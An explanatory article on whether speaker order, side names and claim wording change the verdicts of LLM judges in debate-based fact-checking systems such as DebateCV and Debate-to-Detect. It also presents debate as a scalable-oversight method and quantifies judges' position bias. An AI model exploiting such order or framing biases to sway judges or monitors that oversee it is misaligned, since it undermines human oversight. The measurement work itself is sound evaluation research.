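# Do speaker order and wording change the verdict of an LLM judge in debate-based verification?

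## How debate-based verification works and what can be reordered or reworded

An LLM judge is a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, used to evaluate material. It might choose the better of two answers, score an essay, or decide whether a claim is true. In debate-based verification, two other language models first argue about a claim, one for it and one against, and the judge gives its verdict after reading their arguments. A system that sorts claims into true and false this way is a debate-based detector, and developers have built several for news and political statements. It is an open question whether their verdicts change with things unrelated to the truth of the claim, such as who speaks first, what the two sides are called, or how the claim is worded.

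A simpler method than debate is to give one model the claim, along with any evidence a search has found, and ask whether the claim is true. *Debating Truth* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a case where this failed, on the claim that "52% of Nigeria's current population lives in urban areas." The search had found a figure of 36% for 2008 and a more recent one of 52%. HerO, a leading single-model system, relied on the older figure and rejected the claim. A second model assigned to defend the claim would presumably have pointed out the date. The main argument for debate is that a reader who misses a flaw can still recognise it once someone else has found it. Human fact-checkers work on the same principle, and He and colleagues based their design on PolitiFact, a fact-checking organisation whose staff attack each other's assessments in "star chamber" sessions.

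### One claim from start to finish

DebateCV, a system built by He and colleagues, has three agents, each a language model with a role and instructions. Two of them debate a claim using the same evidence. The Affirmative must support the claim and the Negative must refute it, regardless of what either model would have answered if asked directly. The third agent, the Moderator, is the judge.

In an imagined debate on the Nigeria claim, the Affirmative opens with the 52% figure and notes that the claim is about the current population. The Negative, which has read that speech, answers that another source gives 36% and asks whether the two sources count the same settlements as urban. In the second round, the Affirmative replies that the 36% figure is from 2008. The Negative can't rebut the date, so it argues further that the sources may define "urban" differently. Every speech goes into a written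 transcript. After each round, the Moderator summarises the arguments, identifies the remaining disagreements, and ends the debate if no new arguments are emerging. It then issues a verdict with a written justification. On AVeriTeC, the collection of real fact-checked claims that He and colleagues used, the possible verdicts are "supported", "refuted", "not enough evidence" and "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking".

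He and colleagues found that their debaters argued well but the Moderator still had difficulty judging complex claims, so they trained the Moderator further on synthetic debates. The full method beat earlier ones by 3.0% in accuracy with the evidence that human fact-checkers had used, and by 1.8% with evidence from an automatic search. These gains are modest and were measured on 500 claims. If speaker order alone changed a few verdicts in a hundred, its effect would be as large as the whole improvement.

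Debate as a method of verification comes from AI safety. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a way for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Two agents see a question, each states an answer, they take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the winner. The method depends on the conjecture that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which the paper treated as a question for experiment. Later researchers used language models as judges. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used them as stand-ins for people, and mostly chose judges weaker than the debaters. A separate line of work began with *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023), in which several copies of a model answered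 a question, read each other's answers and revised their own, with no judge. Accuracy on biographies of computer scientists rose from 66.0% for a single model to 73.8%. Researchers then applied debate to misinformation, in DebateCV and in systems such as that of *Debate-to-Detect* (Han, Zheng and Tang, 2025), which was also tested with the speakers reversed and the sides renamed. How much debate helps an LLM judge remains unsettled. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) found a clear gain for human judges and mixed results for models.

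### Who speaks first, and what the judge reads first

The obvious way to test for an effect of order is to put the Negative's speeches above the Affirmative's in the finished transcript and ask the judge again. This changes the presentation order, which is the order in which the judge reads the finished arguments, without changing their wording. J(c; a, n) denotes the verdict on claim c when the argument a for it appears above the argument n against it. The judge passes the test if J(c; a, n) = J(c; n, a). It has a position bias if, over many claims, its verdicts systematically favour whichever side appears first, or whichever appears last.

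The swap test doesn't work on the Nigeria debate, though, because DebateCV runs a sequential debate, in which each speaker sees the earlier speeches of the same round. The Negative's opening speech is a reply, and after the swap the judge would read it before the speech it answers. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) had the same problem when they compared debate formats in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*. They concluded that swapping the arguments of a sequential debate would make the exchange incoherent, and that the nearest substitute was to alternate which debater opened.

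Alternating the opener changes the speaking order, meaning the order in which the agents talk while the debate is being generated, so it can change what they say. If the Affirmative opens, its speech depends only on the claim, a = f(c), and the Negative's depends on the claim and that speech, n = g(c, a). If the Negative opens, its speech is n′ = g(c), and the Affirmative replies with a′ = f(c, n′). In general n′ differs from n and a′ from a, so the result is a new debate. In the first version, the Affirmative opens with 52% and the Negative looks for a flaw in that figure. In the second, the Negative opens with 36%, and the Affirmative can rebut it immediately by mentioning 2008. The judge reads different arguments even though the claim, the evidence, the models and their stances are the same. If the verdict changes, the judge may still have followed the better case both times.

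Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026), in *When Order Matters*, make the same distinction for debates in which the agents settle the answer by majority vote. They separate rearranging viewpoints within a fixed input from changing the order in which agents speak, which "alters the interaction history itself" because every speech after the first responds to something. They measure the total effect of speaking order, including its effect on later speeches.

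A small experiment by Irving and colleagues shows that speaker order can affect the outcome even when the judge has no bias towards either position. Two programs disagreed about which handwritten digit an image showed, and took turns revealing single pixels of it to an image classifier, which served as judge. The classifier received only the positions and values of the revealed pixels, with no record of who had revealed which or when, so it could not favour the first or the last speaker. Even so, the honest player won more often when it moved second. In six-pixel games where the liar had to commit to one false digit from the start, the honest player won 87.4% of games when it moved first and 90.4% when it moved second. When the liar did not have to commit in advance, the figures were 67.4% and 81.5%. The second player can do anything the first could have done, and can also respond to the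 first player's moves.

In a text debate, the second speaker also speaks last, so the opponent can't rebut the final speech. Irving and colleagues foresaw that one speaking position might have an advantage. They suggested holding two debates with the order reversed and letting the judge compare overall performance, though this doubles the reading. They also suggested a handicap, like the extra points given to the second player in Go. Experimenters have mostly adopted simultaneous debate, in which both sides write each round without seeing the other's speech for that round. From the second round on, each side can rebut what the opponent wrote in earlier rounds. Carro and colleagues chose this format for their 2026 experiments to avoid giving the second speaker an advantage.

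In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had the judge read every debate twice, once in each speaker order. This is a clean test of order because neither speech in a round replies to the other, so the two can be swapped and the transcript still makes sense. The debaters wrote three rounds of speeches, with at most 150 words per speech. During the debate, each debater received a copy of the transcript with its own arguments listed first, so neither was always in second place.

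Studies that test both orders differ in whether they reuse the same debates. When Kenton and colleagues checked their judges for positional bias, they generated new debates for the reverse order, and they note in a footnote that Khan and colleagues had kept the old ones. With new debates, any bias in the judge is mixed with the ordinary variation between one generated debate and the next. In the same footnote, citing private communication, Kenton and colleagues add that when Khan and colleagues used a single order, the first answer was always the correct one. That arrangement would make a judge that leaned towards first answers look more accurate than it is.

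Some designs leave less to reorder. In *MRAFnd* (2026), a fake-news detector, two analyst agents with opposite sets of findings write their reports independently, and an arbiter reads both only if they disagree. There is no speaking order to reverse, but the arbiter can still be given the reports in either order. The claim-checking panel in *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) replaces the LLM judge with a fixed rule that combines the verdicts of three agents. The rule doesn't use the agents' arguments, so the order of those arguments can't affect how it combines the verdicts. But the agents read each other's first-round arguments before they settle on a verdict, so order could still affect the verdicts themselves.

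### Verdict lists, names and wording

The option order is the order in which the judge's instructions list the possible verdicts, such as "supported or refuted" or "refuted or supported". Changing it alters one line of the instructions and leaves the transcript unchanged. AVeriTeC has four verdicts, so that line can be ordered in 24 ways. In experiments with two candidate answers, option order tends to change together with presentation order. The check that Khan and colleagues recommend, as Kenton and colleagues describe it, swaps the order of the answers and the order of the debaters together. If the verdict then changes, it is unclear whether the order of the answers, the order of the debaters, or both made the difference.

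Side labels are the names of the two sides, such as Affirmative and Negative, Supporter and Skeptic, A and B, or Pro and Con. Renaming the sides changes only the word the judge sees at the head of each speech, as long as the new names stay out of the debaters' own instructions. A model given the role of "Skeptic" may argue differently from one given the role of "Negative", which would change the transcript too. Names can also be confounded with order. Kenton and colleagues call their debaters Alice and Bob, and Alice's argument always appears before Bob's, so a judge that favors the name "Alice" would look the same as one that favors whichever argument comes first. Distinguishing the two biases would require swapping the names and the order separately.

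Swapping the debaters' stances is different from changing speaker order or wording. Khan and colleagues also had each pair of models argue both ways, because some answers are easier to defend than others. This makes comparisons between debaters fairer, but it changes little when both sides run on the same model with the same settings, as they often do.

The last thing to vary is the wording of the claim or of the arguments. For example, the Nigeria claim could read "Of the people now living in Nigeria, 52% are in urban areas." If a rewording keeps the meaning but changes the verdict, that is a wording effect. When the change is made matters here too. Rewording the claim before the debate also changes what the debaters read, so they may write new speeches, much as they do after a change of speaking order. Rewording only the judge's copy of the claim, or a finished speech, changes the phrasing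 the judge sees but keeps the substance of the debate fixed.

### When a changed verdict is legitimate

The share of Nigerians who live in urban areas doesn't depend on which program opened the debate, or on whether its opponent was called Negative or Skeptic. If the verdict depends on such things, the developer who set them has partly decided the verdict, probably without knowing it, and a user who runs the detector once can't tell. The cause may be a biased judge or a new speaking order that produced a worse debate. The distinction doesn't matter to that user, but it matters a great deal to anyone trying to repair the system, because a better judge would fix the bias but might do nothing to improve the debate.

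A judge may still take the order of a debate into account. In a sequential transcript, the final speech goes unanswered because the opponent had no turn left, and a careful judge would not treat that silence as a concession. Using order this way should make verdicts more consistent. When the evidence supports neither side, a detector with a "not enough evidence" verdict can return it whatever the order, but one that has to choose between true and false may decide on an irrelevant detail. Consistency is only a minimum requirement, since a judge that answered "refuted" to everything would pass every reordering and rewording test.

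It can be hard to tell whether rewording a claim has kept its meaning. A workable standard is that two phrasings make the same claim if no possible state of Nigeria would make one true and the other false. In "52% of Nigeria's current population lives in urban areas", replacing "current" with "in 2008" fails this standard. The evidence that supported the original claim refutes the new one, so a judge should change its verdict. Smaller edits can also change the meaning. Removing "current" leaves the year unspecified, and "cities" may cover fewer places than "urban areas". Replacing "52%" with "more than half" makes a different claim, because it would also be true at 70%, though the correct verdict happens to be the same. Negating the claim, as in "It is false that 52% of Nigeria's current population lives in urban areas", reverses the correct verdict, so a judge that gives the same verdict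 on both versions is at fault.

Arguments are harder than claims to reword without changing their content, because more of what they contain counts as evidence. If a rewrite of the Affirmative's speech adds the year of its source, the judge has new information. If "one survey suggests" becomes "surveys show", the speech claims stronger evidence, and a judge that moves towards it is responding to content, even if the stronger claim is unsupported.

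A by-product of the 2025 experiments by Carro and colleagues suggests that it is not rare for rewording to shift a model's answer. They wanted questions on which each of four models held a stable opinion, so they paraphrased 300 questions and discarded any on which at least one model was inconsistent between versions, which left 145. The questions were moral dilemmas and matters of contested opinion, where a model's answer is presumably easier to change than on a population figure with a source attached.

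## How the stability of a verdict is measured, and what ordinary LLM judging shows

Most of the evidence on order effects comes from pairwise judging, a simpler task than debate. An LLM judge reads a question and two finished answers and picks the better one. The answers don't reply to each other, so a researcher can swap them and ask the judge again. The measures from this work also apply to debate, with the Affirmative and the Negative in place of the two answers.

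### Flips and their direction

Suppose a judge decides N claims twice, once with each side in first place. The flip rate is the share of claims on which the verdict changes:

F = (claims with different verdicts in the two orders) / N

*Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) defines a position flip in the same way and notes that finding flips requires judging every pair twice, including the pairs that turn out to be stable. The paper tries to avoid the second judgment by predicting flips from the judge's internal activations during the first. On all four judges tested, these predictions beat a baseline that had no access to the activations.

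The flip rate doesn't show which position benefits. If the judge must always name a winner, a flip means either that the side in first place won both times or that the side in second place did. With f for the number of claims of the first kind and s for the second, the directional bias is

D = (f − s) / N

D is positive for a judge that leans towards the first position, and its absolute value can't exceed F. If the judge may also answer "not enough evidence", some flips favour neither position and count towards F but not D.

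Take two judges that each decide 200 claims in both orders, and each change 12 verdicts.

| | Judge X | Judge Y |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict in both orders | 188 | 188 |
| First side wins both times (f) | 6 | 11 |
| Second side wins both times (s) | 6 | 1 |
| Flip rate (F) | 6% | 6% |
| Directional bias (D) | 0 | 5 percentage points |
| Exact McNemar test, two-sided | p = 1 | p ≈ 0.006 |

The exact McNemar test uses only the 12 flipped claims. It gives the probability that 12 tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as the flips did. Twelve tosses have 2¹² = 4,096 equally likely outcomes. Thirteen contain at most one tail and another 13 contain at most one head, so the probability of a split of 11 to 1 or more uneven is 26/4,096, or about 0.006. Judge X's flips split 6 to 6, and every outcome is at least that uneven, so p = 1.

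That result doesn't rule out an order effect in Judge X. Its verdicts might favour the first side on some kinds of claim and the second side on others, and the test would miss this because it only detects an overall preference for the first or the second side. Judge X's flips could also be unrelated to order.

### Flips that would have happened anyway

A language model can give different answers to the same input. The repeat-run flip rate, R, is the share of verdicts that change when the identical procedure is run again. If R is 5% for Judge X, a repeat run would change about 10 of its 200 verdicts. The order swap changed 12, so order needs to explain only two of those flips, or one percentage point of the 6%. It may explain none, because if each verdict independently had a 5% chance of flipping, 12 or more would flip about 30% of the time.

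Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, call this difference the excess, E = F − R. They count it as a bias only when the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for E is above 5 percentage points. They compared LLM judges with typed decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. Most of the decision models almost never change a verdict on repetition. The typical decision model looked more robust than the typical LLM judge of 2026 in eight of eleven bias tests when judged by raw flips, but in only three when judged by the excess.

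With R at 5%, Judge Y also has an excess of one point, but order still matters here, because 11 of its 12 flipped verdicts went the same way. Noise can explain the number of flips but not this imbalance, since random flips are equally likely to go either way. If a judge picks the Affirmative with probability p in either order, the side that speaks first wins both times with probability p(1 − p), and so does the side that speaks second.

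A bias toward the first speaker on close calls would produce this pattern. Suppose 178 of the 200 claims are clear, and on the other 22 the judge picks whichever side speaks first 65% of the time. A second run in the same order changes 2 × 0.65 × 0.35 = 45.5% of the close calls, or about 10 verdicts. Swapping the order changes 0.65² + 0.35² = 54.5% of them, or about 12. In roughly nine of those 12, the judge picks the first speaker both times, and in roughly three it picks the second speaker both times. The excess is only one percentage point, while the directional bias is 3.3. Lukassen and colleagues acknowledge that the excess can understate the bias of an inconsistent judge, but they consider the difference small for the mostly consistent judges they tested. For a noisier judge, it seems safer to report D as well.

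*Who Judges Matters* (2026) notes that the same formula, 2p(1 − p), never exceeds 50%, so independent random error can't fully explain a swap that reverses more than half of all verdicts. In the panel of judges it examines, 55.4% of pairs had a different winner after the swap. The paper estimates that about 88% of the choices made by one judge, a Gemma model, simply followed the first position. The Llama and Qwen judges had reversal rates below 50%, which alone can't distinguish random error from a mild position bias.

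The 5% in the example is realistic. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four judges ten times each on identical inputs at temperature zero. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words, and many developers expect a setting of zero to guarantee the same answer every time. Gemini 2.5 Pro still had flip rates of 4.9% and 5.3% on two standard collections of prompts, and rates across judges ranged from 0.13% to 9.7%. Ayyagari suspects hardware differences and rounding differences that depend on which other requests the server is processing, but didn't isolate a cause. In a pilot with the answers swapped, one judge's run-to-run flip rate was nearly the same in both orders, at 2.86% and 2.89%. In experiments by Lukassen and colleagues, the five LLM judges from 2026 changed between 1.8% and 9.3% of their verdicts when given the same question and the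 same two answers a second time.

Published "flip rates" don't all measure the same thing. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) put 29 questions to two small OpenAI judges 50 times each and measured the share of runs that went against the majority verdict, which averaged 13.6%. Two runs picked at random disagree more often than that. If 86% of runs on a question favour one answer, the flip rate by this definition is 14%, but two random runs differ 2 × 0.86 × 0.14 = 24% of the time. The pairs of answers were deliberately close in quality, so the figure is best read as a stress test. It probably also includes some order effect, because the order of the answers varied at random between runs.

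If an experiment swaps the order of finished arguments, the right comparison is a second run of the judge on the unchanged transcript. If reversing the speaking order means generating a new debate, as it did for Kenton and colleagues, the comparison should be a second debate generated in the original order.

### Scores that move without changing the winner

Some judges score each side instead of naming a winner, or do both. The score deviation is the average absolute change in a side's score when the order changes:

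S = average of |score in order 1 − score in order 2|

If the Affirmative gets 8 out of 10 when it speaks first and 7 when it speaks second, while the Negative gets 5 both times, the winner is the same and the claim adds nothing to the flip rate, even though the Affirmative's score has changed by a point. The average of the signed score changes shows whether scores tend to be higher in one position.

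Score deviation also needs a repeat-run baseline. Lukassen and colleagues measured how far a decision model's probability, on a scale from 0 to 1, moved when the same prompt was repeated. It moved by 0.003 for the typical model but by about 0.10 for Solar Decide, so a shift of 0.05 would be informative for most of the models but would tell us very little about Solar Decide. Scores often changed without a change of winner. In each of four tests, including the swap, the typical model kept its verdict while its probability moved by more than 0.10 on 19 to 24% of prompts, about as often as its verdict flipped.

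### What average accuracy hides

When the correct verdicts are known, it seems natural to compare the judge's accuracy in the two orders. The accuracy gap is

G = (accuracy in order 1) − (accuracy in order 2)

The accuracy gap between two orders depends on which orders are compared. Suppose a judge decides 200 claims, 100 true and 100 false. It gets 120 right in either order, and on the other 80, half of them true, it picks whichever side comes first. With the Affirmative first, it is right on the 120 and on the 40 true claims among the 80, so its accuracy is 80%. With the Negative first, it is right on the 120 and on the 40 false claims, which is again 80%. The gap is zero, although swapping the order changes the verdict on 40% of the claims, always in favor of the side that comes first.

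Sorting the same verdicts by the correct side's position shows the effect. The judge is right on all 200 claims (100%) when the correct side is first, but on only 120 (60%) when it is second. For a judge that must name a winner, this second version of the gap equals the directional bias, because a claim that the first side wins in both orders adds a correct verdict when the correct side is first and an error when it is second. A claim that the second side wins in both orders does the reverse.

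Averaging over both orders hides the problem even more thoroughly. A claim whose verdict flips is right once and wrong once, so it always contributes half a correct verdict:

average accuracy = (share of claims right in both orders) + F/2

The judge in this example has an average accuracy of 60% + 20% = 80%. A judge that never flips and is right on 80% of claims has the same average, but swapping the order would reverse the first judge's verdict on two claims in five. If the order is random, the average is a valid estimate of accuracy, but it does not measure stability.

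Testing a single order can mislead more than averaging over orders if the correct answer always comes first, as it reportedly did in Khan and colleagues' single-order experiments. Lukassen and colleagues found the same flaw in CALM, the benchmark they built on, and shuffled the order before running their tests.

### Judging the Judges, and the role of close calls

*Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed study of position bias in pairwise judging. It covers 15 judges and over 150,000 evaluations. The judges compared answers from about 40 models with a fixed baseline answer, on MTBench (general tasks such as writing, maths and coding) and DevBench (software design). Nearly all the judges are from 2023 and 2024, so the study's figures are dated, but its measures are still useful.

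Repetition stability, RS, is the share of repeated runs that give the most common verdict, averaged over questions. If C(k, j) is the number of times the judge chose option k in n(j) runs on question j, then

RS = average over j of [max over k of C(k, j)] / n(j)

Position consistency (PC) is the share of pairs on which the same answer wins after the swap, so the flip rate is 1 − PC. Preference fairness (PF) ranges from −1, for a judge that always picks the first answer, to +1, for one that always picks the second. A PF of 0 means the judge favors neither position overall.

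Shi and colleagues present PF as a combination of two older measures. Let p be the number of inconsistent pairs that favour the first position and r the number that favour the second. Their raw score multiplies each count by its share of the inconsistent pairs and takes the difference:

r × r/(r + p) − p × p/(r + p) = (r² − p²)/(r + p) = r − p

The two measures reduce to a difference of counts. After rescaling, PF is the directional bias D with its sign reversed, at least when the judge has only two options. Judge Y would have a PF of −0.05 and a PC of 0.94.

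On MTBench, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest consistency, 0.82, and almost no lean toward either position (PF of 0.02 and 0.01). Shi and colleagues correctly concluded that the position bias of capable judges isn't random, because repetition stability (RS) was above 0.95 for the best of them, but noise still accounts for a fair part of the flips. With three runs per question, a two-to-one split has a stability of 2/3, and two runs picked from it disagree 2/3 of the time, so the flip rate between repeated runs is about 2 × (1 − RS). Claude 3.5 Sonnet's stability of 0.96 therefore implies that around 8% of its verdicts would change on a second run, compared with the 18% that changed after the swap. This comparison is rough because the repeated runs covered only a sample of the questions. GPT-4o is a clearer case of non-random bias, since its stability was 1.00 and its consistency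 0.76, so almost none of its 24% of flips can be noise.

Position bias also depended on the task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed none on MTBench but favoured the second answer on DevBench, with a PF of 0.22. GPT-4 shifted slightly towards the first answer, from a PF of 0.02 on MTBench to −0.13 on DevBench. A developer who tests a judge on one kind of material therefore can't assume that its bias will have the same size or direction on another.

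Shi and colleagues found that judges were least consistent when the two answers were close in quality. They measured quality by the judges' own verdicts, so part of this relation is arithmetic. An answering model's win rate counts each pair it won in both orders as a win and each tie or inconsistent pair as half a win, and the quality gap is the distance of that rate from one half. If all of a model's pairs are inconsistent, its win rate is exactly one half and its gap is zero, however good its answers are. More generally, the gap cannot exceed half the share of pairs judged consistently.

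The decision models provide better evidence for the same conclusion, because their confidence on the original prompt is measured separately from the later flip. Lukassen and colleagues pooled most of their tests, including the swap, and found that 30% of verdicts with a probability below 0.6 flipped, compared with 3% of those above 0.9. Flips were similarly concentrated in Ayyagari's repeat runs. Gemini 2.5 Pro's flip rate was about 40% on the prompts where its verdict changed at all.

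It is less clear how much closeness matters compared with the choice of judge. In Shi and colleagues' regressions, the quality gap was the strongest predictor of consistency on MTBench, just ahead of the judge's identity, but on DevBench the judge's identity mattered far more than the quality gap. Answer length made almost no difference on either benchmark. A debate detector presumably has to judge many close cases, because its debaters often run on the same model and are told to make the best case they can for each side.

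### Judges of 2026

Position bias in LLM judges has fallen a long way since 2024. Lukassen and colleagues used the same prompts to test five LLM judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and two older ones, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. Swapping the answers gave an excess of at most 6 percentage points for the newer judges, none of which met the study's threshold for a bias, and of 37 and 21 points for the older two. The study also tested eight new decision models, and all of them met the threshold, with an excess of up to 24 points. Two of these have the same underlying model as Qwen3.8-27B, one of the five newer LLM judges that did not meet it. The prompts instructed every judge to ignore the order of the answers.

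Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested the effect of changing only the judge. They compared four sizes of the Qwen3 model, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of MiniMax. On LLMBar, a set of 419 answer pairs designed to mislead judges, swapping the order of the answers flipped 32.0% of the smallest Qwen3 model's verdicts and between 11.7% and 14.7% of those from the MiniMax releases. Across the eight judges, the more accurate ones tended to flip less (correlation −0.957). But the newest MiniMax release, MiniMax-M2.7, had the highest flip rate of the four, at 14.7%, and upgrading from one MiniMax release to the next brought no statistically significant gain in accuracy.

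These are raw flip rates from pairs chosen to be difficult, which may be why they are higher than Lukassen and colleagues' excess figures. The correlation comes from eight models and one dataset.

Yang and colleagues also ran a small debate experiment, in which two judges argued over a verdict for up to three rounds. When a weak judge faced a strong one, accuracy rose by as much as 31.7 percentage points between the first round and the final verdict. Yang and colleagues advise against attributing this gain to debate, because their program recorded an unreadable first-round verdict as a vote for answer A and didn't log how often that happened. In a swap test, the same fault would make a judge whose output was often unreadable appear to choose A in both orders, and the researcher would see a strong bias towards the first position that came entirely from the software.

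In the broadest survey so far, *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges in March and April 2026. For 17 of the judges, they measured both stability on repetition and the flip rate after a swap. The answer pairs came from MT-Bench, where the reference is human preference, and JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct. The table gives test–retest reliability as Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement between repeated runs, corrects for chance, and equals 1 when the runs agree perfectly.

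| Judge | Test–retest reliability, MT-Bench | Flip rate after swap, MT-Bench | Flip rate after swap, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.932 | 11.4% | 10.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.954 | 7.7% | 25.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.959 | 12.7% | 38.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 12.2% | 21.9% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 18.9% | 36.7% |
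| Average of all 17 | 0.944 | 9.9% | 17.3% |

JudgeBench is harder and closer to claim verification, since its answers are right or wrong. The average flip rate rose from 9.9% to 17.3% there, though the two steadiest judges became steadier. Cheap judges did worst, which matters for detectors that must process many claims. Norman and colleagues switched off or restricted the built-in reasoning of models such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to keep the comparison even, so these models might do better, or at least differently, with reasoning on.

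Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash both had a test–retest reliability above 0.95 and a position bias above 0.10, at 0.192 for Qwen and 0.125 for Gemini. The bias figures need some caution. Position bias is defined as the distance between 0.5 and the first answer's share of wins over both orders. For a judge that always names a winner, this is half of D, so it can't exceed half the flip rate. Qwen's 0.192 is slightly larger than its whole flip rate of 0.189. MT-Bench allows ties, and if these count in the total, they lower the first answer's share of wins even when the judge favors neither position, which may explain part of the mismatch. The result doesn't depend on the bias figure, because on MT-Bench only 0.5% of Qwen's repeated verdicts went against its own majority, while 18.9% of its verdicts changed after a swap.

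### How a judge can be repeatable and biased

This combination, which Norman and colleagues call a "consistency–bias paradox", is not contradictory, because repeating a judgment keeps the order fixed and so repeats any effect the order has. A judge that always chose the first answer would give the same verdict on every repetition and change every verdict after a swap. Llama 4 Scout, one of seven newer open models that Shi and colleagues added to their tests, came close to this pattern on DevBench, except that practically all of its flips went to the second answer. Its repetition stability was 0.98 and its consistency 0.12. On MTBench, the same model had a consistency of 0.79 and hardly favored either position.

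Lowering the temperature or taking a majority vote over repeated runs doesn't correct a bias caused by argument order, because both reduce only random variation in the judge's verdicts. Yagubyan found that a majority of 11 runs matched the verdict of 50 runs 95% of the time on average. But if all 11 runs use the same order, the majority verdict will be whichever one that order favours. A developer who runs a detector's judge five times on one transcript and gets "refuted" each time has learned that the judge isn't noisy on that claim. To find out whether the verdict depends on the order of the arguments, the developer would have to swap them and run the judge again, which can also partly correct the bias.

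A developer also cannot assume that a judge's result on one dataset will hold on another. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a flip rate of 12.3% and a position bias of only 0.041 on MT-Bench in the survey by Norman and colleagues, and it was the most repeatable of Ayyagari's judges. *BayesJudge* (2026) tested the same model on SummEval, a collection of article summaries, and counted 908 cases of position-dependent judgment. In 794 of them the model chose whichever summary came second, and in one it chose whichever came first. GPT-4o-mini had 329 cases, 273 of them favouring the second summary. DeepSeek V4 Flash had 142, with a much weaker positional preference.

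## A complete detector tested with speakers swapped and sides renamed

The judges in the pairwise experiments compared finished answers, but a debate-based detector also has to produce the arguments. Han and colleagues tested a complete detector, Debate-to-Detect, by reversing its speaking order and, separately, by renaming the two sides. Few verdicts changed, and they concluded that the system is robust to both. But they didn't measure how often verdicts change when the same setup is run again, so it's hard to tell how many of the changes came from order or names. The judges may also have a bias that neither test could reveal.

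### How Debate-to-Detect reaches a verdict

Debate-to-Detect classifies news items as real or fake. All of its agents run on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and argue from what it learned in training, without searching for evidence.

The system first prompts the model to name the item's domain in one or two words, such as "health" or "politics". The model then writes a short professional profile for each agent. In an earlier version of their paper, Han and colleagues give the example of a public health expert with over 15 years of experience and a master's degree. Each side has four debaters. The Affirmative always argues that the item is real, and the Negative always argues that it is fake.

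The debate has four stages: opening statements, rebuttals, one round of free debate, and closing statements. The Affirmative starts. Before each turn, the next speaker receives a summary of the debate so far, which Han and colleagues call the shared memory.

In the fifth stage, the judgement, one judge writes a neutral synopsis, and five others then score the two sides, each on a single dimension: factuality, source reliability, reasoning quality, clarity or ethics. Each of the five divides seven points between the sides, for example 5 to 2, and the side with more points in total wins. The totals can't tie, because the scores are whole numbers and add up to 35, which is odd. One debate was about whether drinking high-proof liquor prevents COVID-19. The Affirmative misquoted a doctor, and the Negative replied by citing the original interview. The Negative won by 25 points to 10, though it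 led by only 4 to 3 on clarity.

Factuality counts for no more than clarity or ethics. If the Affirmative lost factuality and source reliability 3 to 4 each but won each of the other three dimensions 4 to 3, it would win 18 to 17 overall, and the system would label the item real.

Han and colleagues measured accuracy on Weibo21, a set of posts from the Chinese social network Weibo, and on FakeNewsDataset, a collection of news and celebrity stories.

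| Method | Accuracy, Weibo21 | Accuracy, FakeNewsDataset |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o asked directly | 67.11% | 66.31% |
| Plain debate: two debaters, one judge | 77.02% | 74.79% |
| RoBERTa, a small model trained for the task | 79.82% | 80.17% |
| Debate-to-Detect, judged on factuality only | 78.88% | 76.72% |
| Debate-to-Detect | 82.17% | 81.65% |

The fourth row comes from an ablation, an experiment that removes one component to see how much it contributes. Judging on factuality alone lowered accuracy by 3.3 points on Weibo21 and 4.9 on FakeNewsDataset, a larger drop than removing the expert profiles or the separate stages caused. Han and colleagues also replaced the model at one stage at a time and measured F1, a score that combines precision and recall. Replacing the model at the judgement stage changed F1 the most, lowering it by 6.87 points with the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo and raising it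 by 3.03 with the stronger GPT-4.1. The system also reached 83.92% accuracy on 596 Chinese news items published after GPT-4o's training data ended, so its accuracy doesn't come simply from memorized fact-checks.

### What changed when the order and the names changed

To test robustness, Han and colleagues drew 100 fake and 100 real items at random from FakeNewsDataset. In one run, they reversed the speaking order of the two sides and kept everything else the same. In the other, they kept the original order but replaced "Affirmative" and "Negative" with "Supporter" and "Skeptic" in all prompts. They then checked whether each verdict matched the original and how far the score had moved on the 35-point scale.

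| Result compared with the original run | Order reversed, fake items | Order reversed, real items | Sides renamed, fake items | Sides renamed, real items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same verdict, score moved by 5 points or less | 90 | 93 | 94 | 96 |
| Same verdict, score moved by 6 to 10 points | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Different verdict, score moved by 5 points or less | 7 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Different verdict, score moved by 6 points or more | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

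Reversing the order changed 12 of 200 verdicts, a flip rate of 6%, and renaming the sides changed nine, or 4.5%. With samples this small, the true rates on similar items could be quite different. The 95% Wilson interval, a margin of error for proportions that works even when counts are low, runs from about 3.5% to 10.2% for the order test and from 2.4% to 8.3% for the renaming test.

The flips also limit how many items the system gets right in both orders. Han and colleagues don't report its accuracy with the order reversed, but if its average accuracy over the two orders on this sample was close to the 81.65% for the whole dataset, it was right in both orders on about 79% of items (the average minus half the flip rate).

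### Close scores and reversed verdicts

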